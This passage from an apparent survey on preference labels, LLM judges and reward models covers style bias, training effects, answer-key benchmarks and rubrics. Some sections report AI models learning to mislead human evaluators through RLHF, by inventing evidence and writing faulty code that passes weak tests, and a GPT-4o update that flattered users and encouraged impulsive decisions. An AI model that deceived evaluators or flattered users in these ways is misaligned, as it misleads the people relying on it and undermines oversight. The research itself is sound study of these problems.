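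Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made that comparison for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the trait. It then rewrote that version without the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. In the paper's example of jargon, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "helps maintain healthy blood pressure". Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated each pair.

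The models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement comes from the small number of human votes. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the more popular version, a judge that always chose that version would still disagree with the majority of three people 35% of the time. People could also call a tie, and the formula counted a majority for a tie as a preference for the plain version.

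The excess also varied a lot by trait. Reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models favored flattery no more than people did.

The reward models' training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 labeled pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, answers with more of a trait tended to get slightly fewer human votes (an average correlation of −0.12), but the reward models were more likely to favor them (+0.36). The reward models seem to have turned weak patterns in the labels into strong preferences,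 though this is an inference from the correlations, since the researchers did not train a second set of models on balanced labels from the start.

They trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer showed the unwanted trait. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favored more than people did. A correction that treats every trait as a bias can therefore make a model favor a trait less than people do.

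*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared how often five LLM judges and people chose Markdown over plain prose when the content was the same. On 30 pairs, people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

The human figure comes from two people, one of whom was Soumik, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs. A third person clicked "Response 1" every time, so Soumik excluded those answers. With 60 verdicts, the true human rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 70%. The judge at 97% is well above that range, but the one at 73% is only slightly above it.

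Even a judge that predicts people's preferences perfectly could choose Markdown more often than they do. If 57% of people prefer Markdown on every pair, a judge that always picks the more popular version will choose it 100% of the time. This exaggerates the gap between models when a leaderboard counts each verdict as a full win. If two models are equally good but only one uses Markdown, a 57% human preference puts them 49 Arena points apart, while a judge that chooses Markdown 97% of the time puts them about 600 points apart.

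The judges' preference may also be partly reasonable. In a larger set of 50 pairs, shown in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for math and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing, where headings are less useful. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing.

Soumik's results also show why agreement with human votes is a poor test for this kind of bias, since agreement can rise while the bias gets worse. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step, score five criteria and judge each pair in both orders raised its agreement with the MT-Bench votes from 58% to 69.5%. But its preference for Markdown (the share of Markdown choices minus the share of prose choices) also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

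In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared automatic judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following, using SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests that they assembled. They found no correlation and concluded that the judges put style before factual accuracy and safety. This is stronger evidence of a problem than disagreement with human raters, because the raters may have the same bias. It doesn't show that the judges learned their preferences from votes, since a language model also learns from ordinary text and from its developer's instructions.

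### How training can enlarge a small preference

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly constant habit. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, a chatbot learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. In theory, DPO changes the odds of producing one version of an answer instead of another as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(r / β)

Here r is the difference in reward implied by the votes, and β controls how closely the chatbot stays to its earlier behavior. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a formatted answer to an otherwise identical plain one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives r = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. If the chatbot originally formatted half its answers and β is 1, it will format 60% of them after training. If β is 0.1, a common setting, it will format 98%. Real training usually stops before reaching this limit, so the change may be much smaller.

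Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by planting a bias. They added signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters who tended to favor names associated with women. Between two otherwise equal answers, a rater with the average bias would choose the one with such a name about 73% of the time. A small chatbot used these names half the time before DPO and 96% of the time afterward.

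With real raters, the effect depended on the feature. Raters in the MultiPref dataset favored longer answers and formatted answers about equally, choosing each around 73% of the time. Training a small model on MultiPref with DPO made its answers a third longer, from an average of 289 tokens to 385. But the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, a change within the margin of error. A preference in the labels therefore doesn't always become stronger in the trained model.

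Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, applies the idea behind style control during training. The developer first names a feature, such as length, and the method adds a term for each rater's liking for it:

log-odds that rater k prefers A = r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)

In this formula, r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers, δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is the strength of the rater's bias. The chatbot learns less from a vote when a rater who likes long answers picks the longer one, and more when that rater picks the shorter one.

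BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift caused by the planted biases and about half of the added length on MultiPref. An automatic judge found no clear loss of quality, although the length comparison is hard to interpret because the judge favored longer answers. An older method that penalizes length directly removed 77 to 89% of the added length, but the resulting model preferred the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length.

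As with style control, the votes alone cannot determine how much of a shared preference to remove. If everyone favors long answers equally, for example, raising every θ_k by 1 and lowering the reward for length by 1 leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The data can show that one rater likes length more than another, but not whether length deserves some credit. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was before DPO, which preserves any bias the model already had. A developer can choose a different target. The method adjusts only the features the developer names.

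### Approval without correctness

When Zheng and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model on 3,000 conversations, its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, rose far more than its score on the knowledge test MMLU. A version trained on about 77 times as much text had almost the same MT-Bench score (6.00 compared with 5.95) but scored 47.1 on MMLU instead of 37.3. The considerable gain in knowledge therefore barely affected GPT-4's grades.

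The first improvement was only partly style, since training on the small set of conversations also raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 0.22 to 0.32. The model learned from conversations that users had shared, not from votes, so the experiment shows more about what GPT-4 rewarded than about what training on preference labels does.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested training on approval more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers knew the correct options and had thorough tests for the programs, so they could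 check whether the answers and programs people approved of were correct.

The rewards came from three sources. For the story answers, one reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another from human judgments of similar arguments. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Afterward, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments.

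| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that were not in the story, and argued more consistently for wrong options. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and people approved wrong answers far less often.

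The texts in the story task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so most human judges could have read only about a fifth of one in the time allowed.

A more serious objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the setup unrealistic. Their longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When the critics repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

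The critics then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the Arena-based reward model the full story. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they put the missing-text problems back, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but the choice of model or prompting must also have mattered.

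Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in this kind of training. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from one reward model because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The original study is still good evidence that people in a hurry approve more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training on Arena votes produces such a model, because a developer would normally let the model read the story.

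### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. According to a note in Meta's announcement, the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality". The downloadable version was a different model.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies, published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said that style and tone had been an important factor in the results. Many of the published answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version entered LMArena's ranking in 32nd place.

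The version that Meta had tuned for conversation did much better with voters than the other one. Meta has not explained how it tuned the model. It may have trained it on Arena votes or with a reward model learned from them, or it may have made many versions and submitted the one that scored best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Choosing the highest of 27 noisy scores would raise the result even if none of the models had learned from votes.

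It is also unclear how much of the lead came from style. With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth instead of second, so length and formatting explained only part of its success. The correction did not adjust for tone, and the tuning may have improved the answers in other ways. A direct test would give both versions of Maverick the same questions and compare their accuracy and their share of the votes.

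### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

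OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The role of the buttons is therefore better documented than the role of votes in Llama 4's case. But OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

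A thumbs-up differs somewhat from a preference label because the user rates a single answer without seeing an alternative. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish user feedback from the judgments of paid annotators, and they accept that user feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products. An annotator reading praise in someone else's conversation has less reason to enjoy it than the user who received it.

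OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The update did well in the company's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were favorable. OpenAI had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready, so user approval in the tests was unlikely to reveal a problem that training on it had caused.

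## Labels decided by a checkable answer

A checkable label depends on a known answer or a test. If a math question has an answer key, or a program has tests to pass, researchers can label each answer right or wrong without relying on user approval or asking anyone which answer they prefer.

### Instruction first, then correctness, then style

JudgeBench uses labels of this kind, based on Tan and colleagues' order of priority: instruction-following, then correctness, then style.

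In the pancake example, both answers adapt the recipe to six people, so neither wins on the first step. Only the short answer gets the milk right, so it wins on the second step, and the layout and the tip about resting the batter don't count. If the friendly answer had the right amount of milk, the choice would come down to style, and the list would probably win. A perfect recipe for eight people would lose on the first step.

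The order applies regardless of how serious an error is. A missing 30 ml of milk decides the label just as missing flour would, even though the rater noticed the error and still wanted the list.

### LLMBar and the agreement of experts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a dataset of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 of the pairs from existing preference datasets, and edited or discarded any pair in which neither answer was objectively better. In the other 319, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction often looks better.

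To make the largest group of these pairs, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar but different one. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. If the original asked for ways to clean with vinegar, for example, the more polished answer might explain how to cook with it. The researchers dropped pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly, then checked the rest by hand.

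Two of the researchers, who had not helped write the pairs, judged 80 LLMBar pairs and agreed on 94%. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 66% for AlpacaFarm, an ordinary preference dataset, and 63% for MT-Bench. The MT-Bench figure counts ties, whereas LLMBar's experts had to pick a winner, so the fairer comparison is with the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found without ties. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.88 for LLMBar and 0.62 for MT-Bench without ties.

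The researchers had removed the pairs most likely to divide people, which explains part of this gain. The experts also answered a narrower question.

A reward model trained on human preference labels picked the right answer in 70% of the ordinary pairs but only 38% of the misleading ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers chose those pairs to be misleading, so the 38% does not measure how often such a model picks the wrong answer in normal use.

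### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

JudgeBench tests the second step, correctness. For its knowledge questions, Tan and colleagues drew 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 college subjects and had GPT-4o answer each one five times. A program compared the final letter with the answer key, and a second model also checked the answer. When the two checks disagreed, usually because of a formatting error, the researchers dropped the answer. In one case, GPT-4o named the correct jaw muscle but wrote its choice as "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", so the program marked it wrong.

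GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of the 1,400 questions. Of these, the researchers kept 11 from each subject and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each question, producing 154 pairs. They made the other pairs in much the same way, but checked the programs with tests instead of an answer key.

| Category | Source of the questions | Pairs | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o solving the questions |
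|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 54.1% | 53.1% |
| Math | LiveBench | 56 | 75.0% | 58.9% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 59.5% | 73.8% |
| All | | 350 | 56.6% | 54.6% |

A judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in swapped order. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, while one that picked an answer at random and kept it in both orders would score 50%.

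Both answers in a pair come from the same model because different models have recognizable styles, and a judge could learn to pick the better model's style without checking the answers. Mixing models would also produce wrong answers that are too easy to spot. When GPT-4o generated all the answers, the right ones averaged 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561.

Right and wrong answers can have the same average length and still differ in length within pairs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that the two answers were within about 15% of each other in length in only 169 of the 350 pairs. In the remaining pairs, the right answer was the longer one half the time, so length didn't indicate which answer was right. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that relies on the similarity between texts, and it scored 47.5%, no better than chance.

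Pairs built from one model's answers are unusually hard for that model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on Tan and colleagues' first set, but 44.8% on a second set of 270 pairs built from its own answers.

### JudgeBench scores in 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a simple prompt and 56.6% when it wrote its own answer first. Current judges score far higher. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and Li and colleagues found 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

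These studies scored the judges more leniently than Tan and colleagues did. Li and colleagues showed each pair once, and Subramanian averaged over the two orders. But if Opus 5.5's 94.7% is a plain average, it must have been right in both orders on at least 89% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues' stricter rule would not lower its score much.

Judging the pairs seems to be hard mostly because the questions are hard to solve. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each about as accurate at judging the pairs as at answering the questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6's accuracy fell to 84.4%. The accuracy of Jev, a fast judge that returns only a probability, rose from 82.3% to 91.4% when it was also given a short reference answer from GPT-5.6.

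### RM-Bench

JudgeBench keeps style roughly constant, so it cannot show whether an attractive style would lead a judge to choose a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both style and correctness. For each of 1,327 prompts, it includes a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. The styles match in three, the right answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three.

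One prompt is a question about Schrödinger's cat. In the correct answer, the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is the same except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". A reward model gave them almost identical scores, 4.48 and 4.47. When a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics was added to the end of the wrong answer, its score rose to 4.66.

A judge that chose only by correctness would score equally well on all three kinds of pair. One that chose only by elaborate style would score 100% when the right answer was more elaborate, 50% when the styles matched and 0% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The earlier model of missed errors gives rough estimates of both influences from real scores. If a judge notices a share d of the errors and otherwise picks the more elaborate answer with probability s, its accuracy is d + (1 − d)s when the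 right answer is more elaborate and d + (1 − d)(1 − s) when the wrong one is. These two accuracies add up to 1 + d.

| Judge | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Estimated d | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 36% | 83% |
| SOLAR 10.7B (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 27% | 42% |
| Jev 1.14 (2026) | 87.6% | 85.3% | 78.5% | 66% | 63% |
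| DReX-Max (2026) | 93.3% | 88.9% | 80.1% | 73% | 75% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average score of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. SOLAR slightly favored short answers. DReX-Max, a fast judge like Jev, still clearly favors elaborate answers, but it detects more errors, so this preference determines fewer of its choices. The estimates are rough because the formula underestimates accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points when the styles match.

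Style barely affected GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. In Li and colleagues' sample of 500 prompts, the model was right 91.8% of the time when the answers matched in style and 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models trained on four preference datasets. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 did worst, with an average accuracy of 52.2%, while the one trained on HH-RLHF reached 60.1%. This fits the worry that Arena votes teach models to reward presentation, but the evidence is weak because a reward model that cannot do the math could also score poorly.

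RM-Bench does not completely separate style from substance. Its short correct answers to chat questions average 40 tokens and its detailed ones 351, so the detailed versions contain much more information. Safety prompts make up a third of the dataset, where the "right" answer is to refuse a harmful request or to help with a harmless one that sounds alarming. Those labels depend on a policy about what chatbots should do rather than on a fact.

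### What an answer key leaves out

Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key, but programs can still check parts of open-ended writing. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses instructions such as ending an email with a given postscript. A program can confirm that the postscript is there, but not that the email is tactful.

A judge that does well on questions with known answers may do badly elsewhere. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% on JudgeBench in Li and colleagues' tests, but it matched human labels only 56% of the time when judging, without a reference, whether 200 general answers contained made-up claims. Some of those labels may be wrong. On a related set of short answers, the researchers rechecked 26 items that both Jev and GPT-6 apparently got wrong, and found that the evidence did not support the original label for 24 of them.

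Longer tasks are hard for judges too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges decided whether AI agents had succeeded in conversations whose outcomes were known. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful conversations, and GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 made each kind of mistake about a quarter of the time. Checking the outcome is much more reliable here than a judge's opinion, but it only works when someone can verify the outcome.

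A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined this in 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to science and math problems. JudgeBench's method may even favor lucky guesses, because it keeps the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. If a model guesses among ten options five times, it has a 41% chance of being right at least once. A pair made from such guesses would contain two equally poor arguments, one of which happened to end with the right letter.

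Checking every step solves this problem where it is possible. A program can verify each line of a formal proof, whereas LLM judges may miss errors. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) planted errors in formal proofs and found that Claude Opus 4.5 was right 52% to 78% of the time, depending on the kind of error.

The answer key may be wrong, as with the MT-Bench references. *ODSA* (2026) notes the same problem in HLE, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and uses only questions from a subset that passed an audit. JudgeBench's labels look sounder. GPT-6 matched them far more often than Jev did, and a person who did not know the labels also favored GPT-6. Of 69 pairs on which the two judges disagreed, this reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

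### Measuring correctness separately

Even a perfect answer key leaves out tone, judgment and much of what makes an answer useful. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that LLMBar does not measure some important qualities, including factual correctness. People who regard presentation as part of quality could fairly object to a leaderboard based only on such tests.

Researchers should first measure correctness against an answer key and report it separately, then ask people to compare answers that are both correct. Raters would then not have to judge correctness, which they find difficult.

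Reporting the results separately matters because the order of priority does not guarantee that the more accurate model ranks first. In the earlier example, a plain model that is always right lost to a polished one that is wrong on 20% of prompts, even when raters noticed every error. The plain model would also lose under Tan and colleagues' order. Two separate scores would show that the plain model is right on every prompt and the polished one on 80%, and that most people prefer the polished model's style. Someone calculating a drug dose and someone writing a party invitation could then reasonably choose different models.

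However, accuracy on exam questions may not predict accuracy on everyday requests. A model that solves competition problems could still answer an everyday question incorrectly. Arena fact-checks ordinary conversations, which are closer to everyday use, but its labels depend on AI search agents rather than a fixed answer key.

We also learn little from these datasets about how people vote. JudgeBench, LLMBar and RM-Bench mainly test automatic judges, and LLMBar's 94% comes from two experts who knew they were judging only whether an answer followed the instruction. Tan and colleagues' claim that ordinary raters favor plausible or longer answers when questions get hard has therefore not been tested on their own pairs. Researchers could test it by showing RM-Bench's pairs to Arena voters without telling them what to look for. They could then use the table's calculation to estimate how many errors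 voters act on and how strongly they otherwise favor the more elaborate answer.

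## Rubrics, separate questions and expert comparisons

A legal memo has no answer key, so someone has to judge its quality. Researchers have proposed three alternatives to a single overall vote from a crowd. Raters can answer separate questions about qualities such as correctness and clarity, so that a strength in one area does not hide a fault in another. Experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, so that every rater checks the same things. Experts can also do the comparisons themselves, since they are more likely than crowd raters to notice errors.

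### Separate ratings

The best-known separate ratings are in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer* (2023) explains that answers in an older dataset were mostly helpful, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. Nvidia therefore had raters score each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A rater who noticed the missing milk could then give the friendly pancake recipe a high score for coherence and a low one for correctness.

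For the next version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people in the United States scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, with at least three raters per answer. The table shows how much the raters agreed, measured by a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
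|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Agreement rose partly because the researchers clarified the guidelines and partly because they and their contractor threw out about half of all the ratings, including many that disagreed with the rest. Two new raters would therefore agree less often than the final figures suggest.

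Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that wordiness did not sway raters. But the correlation could also be near zero because some raters preferred longer answers and others preferred shorter ones, and length was the most common cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2.

The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness is also hard to interpret. Raters may have cared a great deal about correctness, or they may have assumed that a helpful answer was correct. A rough calculation suggests that some of them made that assumption. If raters' errors on the two questions were independent, an agreement of 0.79 would limit the correlation between three-rater averages to about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so raters who misjudged one attribute probably tended to misjudge the other in the same direction, as in the halo effect.

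Separate ratings have not clearly improved reward models either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model trained on all five attributes with one trained on helpfulness alone. The first scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the second 93.0%. Separate ratings are still useful to a developer who wants to know why an answer scored badly.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

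A rubric replaces broad questions with specific ones. For the pancake recipe, an expert might award 5 points for each correct quantity and 2 for a layout that is easy to follow while cooking. The short answer would get 15 of the 17 points and the friendly one 12. If the layout were worth 6 points, the friendly answer would win by 16 to 15. The weights determine how much style counts, but anyone can see and dispute them. The tip about resting the batter earns no points unless the expert included it in the rubric.

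OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians helped produce its 48,562 criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

Physicians often disagree about that decision. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. The resulting kappa is roughly 0.36, lower than for the MT-Bench raters, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

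Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, while the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer test questions could therefore help only a little, since these problems explained about 3% of the variation.

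Language models that grade with rubrics have their own biases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models grade their own answers too generously. The models did, even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. The bias was much weaker, though, than when they compared two answers. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after an adjustment for its general leniency.

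The bias was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. A rubric can stop a pleasant tone from earning points for accuracy, but a grader's taste can still affect the score for whether the tone is suitable.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Rubrics can also replace reward models trained on preference labels. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, argue that such reward models tend to learn superficial features, including length and formatting. In their method, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a good reference answer to work from. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is

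reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the weights)

For example, an "essential" criterion has a weight of 1.0 and an "optional" one has a weight of 0.3. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked better, even though it gives the judge's overall impression more influence.

The researchers trained a small model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations not used in training. The rubric rows use the single-score version.

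| Source of the training reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| LLM judge's single score | 23.9% |
| LLM judge's single score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but so did showing the judge a good reference answer. When the judge had a reference answer, adding the rubric brought a further gain of about 4 percentage points. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favor a model trained with them, though the method also brought a smaller gain on a multiple-choice science test.

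The experiment supports using rubrics over an LLM judge's overall score. It does not test whether rubrics avoid the style bias in preference labels, because none of these rewards came from a reward model trained on human votes.

Other developers have since used rubrics alongside checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes rubrics that penalize bad reasoning in math solutions even when the final answer is right.

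### Comparisons by specialists

Nvidia went back to comparisons for its next dataset but recruited more qualified raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the web but not use language models.

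Reward models trained on these labels scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 percentage points above the previous best reward models. Expertise may have contributed, but the dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, and no ordinary crowd workers labeled the same answers for comparison. After the researchers removed outlying votes, agreement was 0.89 among the science specialists and 0.90 among the general raters, so the specialists did not agree with one another noticeably more than the general raters did.

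### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against comparisons using the same group of lawyers and the same 30 legal tasks. The tasks came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In one, the model had to rewrite a clause about who pays for losses so that it favored the client. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

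The researchers needed answers whose relative quality they knew without asking raters. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They kept the differences fairly subtle. GPT-5.4 picked the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good answer over the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

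The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the intended better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
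| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Under the rubrics, the answer with the higher score counted as the winner, and a tie counted as half a win.

The rubrics did poorly partly because they often gave both answers the same score. This happened in about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels on a single criterion. When the scores differed, the better answer was only slightly more likely to have the higher one. The researchers examined five of the rubrics closely and found that most criteria matched one of the six intended qualities, usually completeness. An intermediate answer could therefore mention what was required and lose little for discussing it in less depth. Other rubrics might have done better.

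The time advantage depends on how many answers there are. Three answers make three pairs, but ten make 45. With six or more answers, comparing every pair takes longer than scoring every answer, at these median times. A leaderboard can skip many pairs by using the Bradley-Terry model. The 4.7 minutes also do not include the time experts spent writing the rubrics.

### Why the two measures look so different

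The two results measure different things, so a win rate of 66.9% can sound mediocre while a rank correlation of 0.908 sounds close to perfect. The win rate measures each judgment separately. The rank correlation is calculated after pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task, and it measures whether the three quality levels come out in the right order.

Pooling judgments turns a modest advantage into a reliable one. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each lawyer is right 54.2% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons put two levels in the right order on 83 to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and pooled rubric scores did so on 53 to 60%.

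With only three levels, the correlation also changes in large steps. Without ties, it is 1 for a task with the right order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and negative for anything worse. Twenty-four tasks in perfect order and six with one such swap would average 0.90, so the pooled comparisons made few mistakes. Random orders would average 0, not far below the rubrics' 0.150.

The rank correlation is more useful to someone building a benchmark with many raters, while the win rate is more useful to someone who will ask one lawyer to choose between two drafts. That lawyer's opinion would be a weak guide. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the answers. We would expect two independent raters who each pick the better answer 66.9% of the time to agree almost exactly that often.

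Even by win rate, the comparisons beat chance by 16.9 percentage points, about four times the rubrics' 4.2. But pooling also strengthens any preference the lawyers share, including any preference for longer answers.

### Longer answers in JudgmentBench

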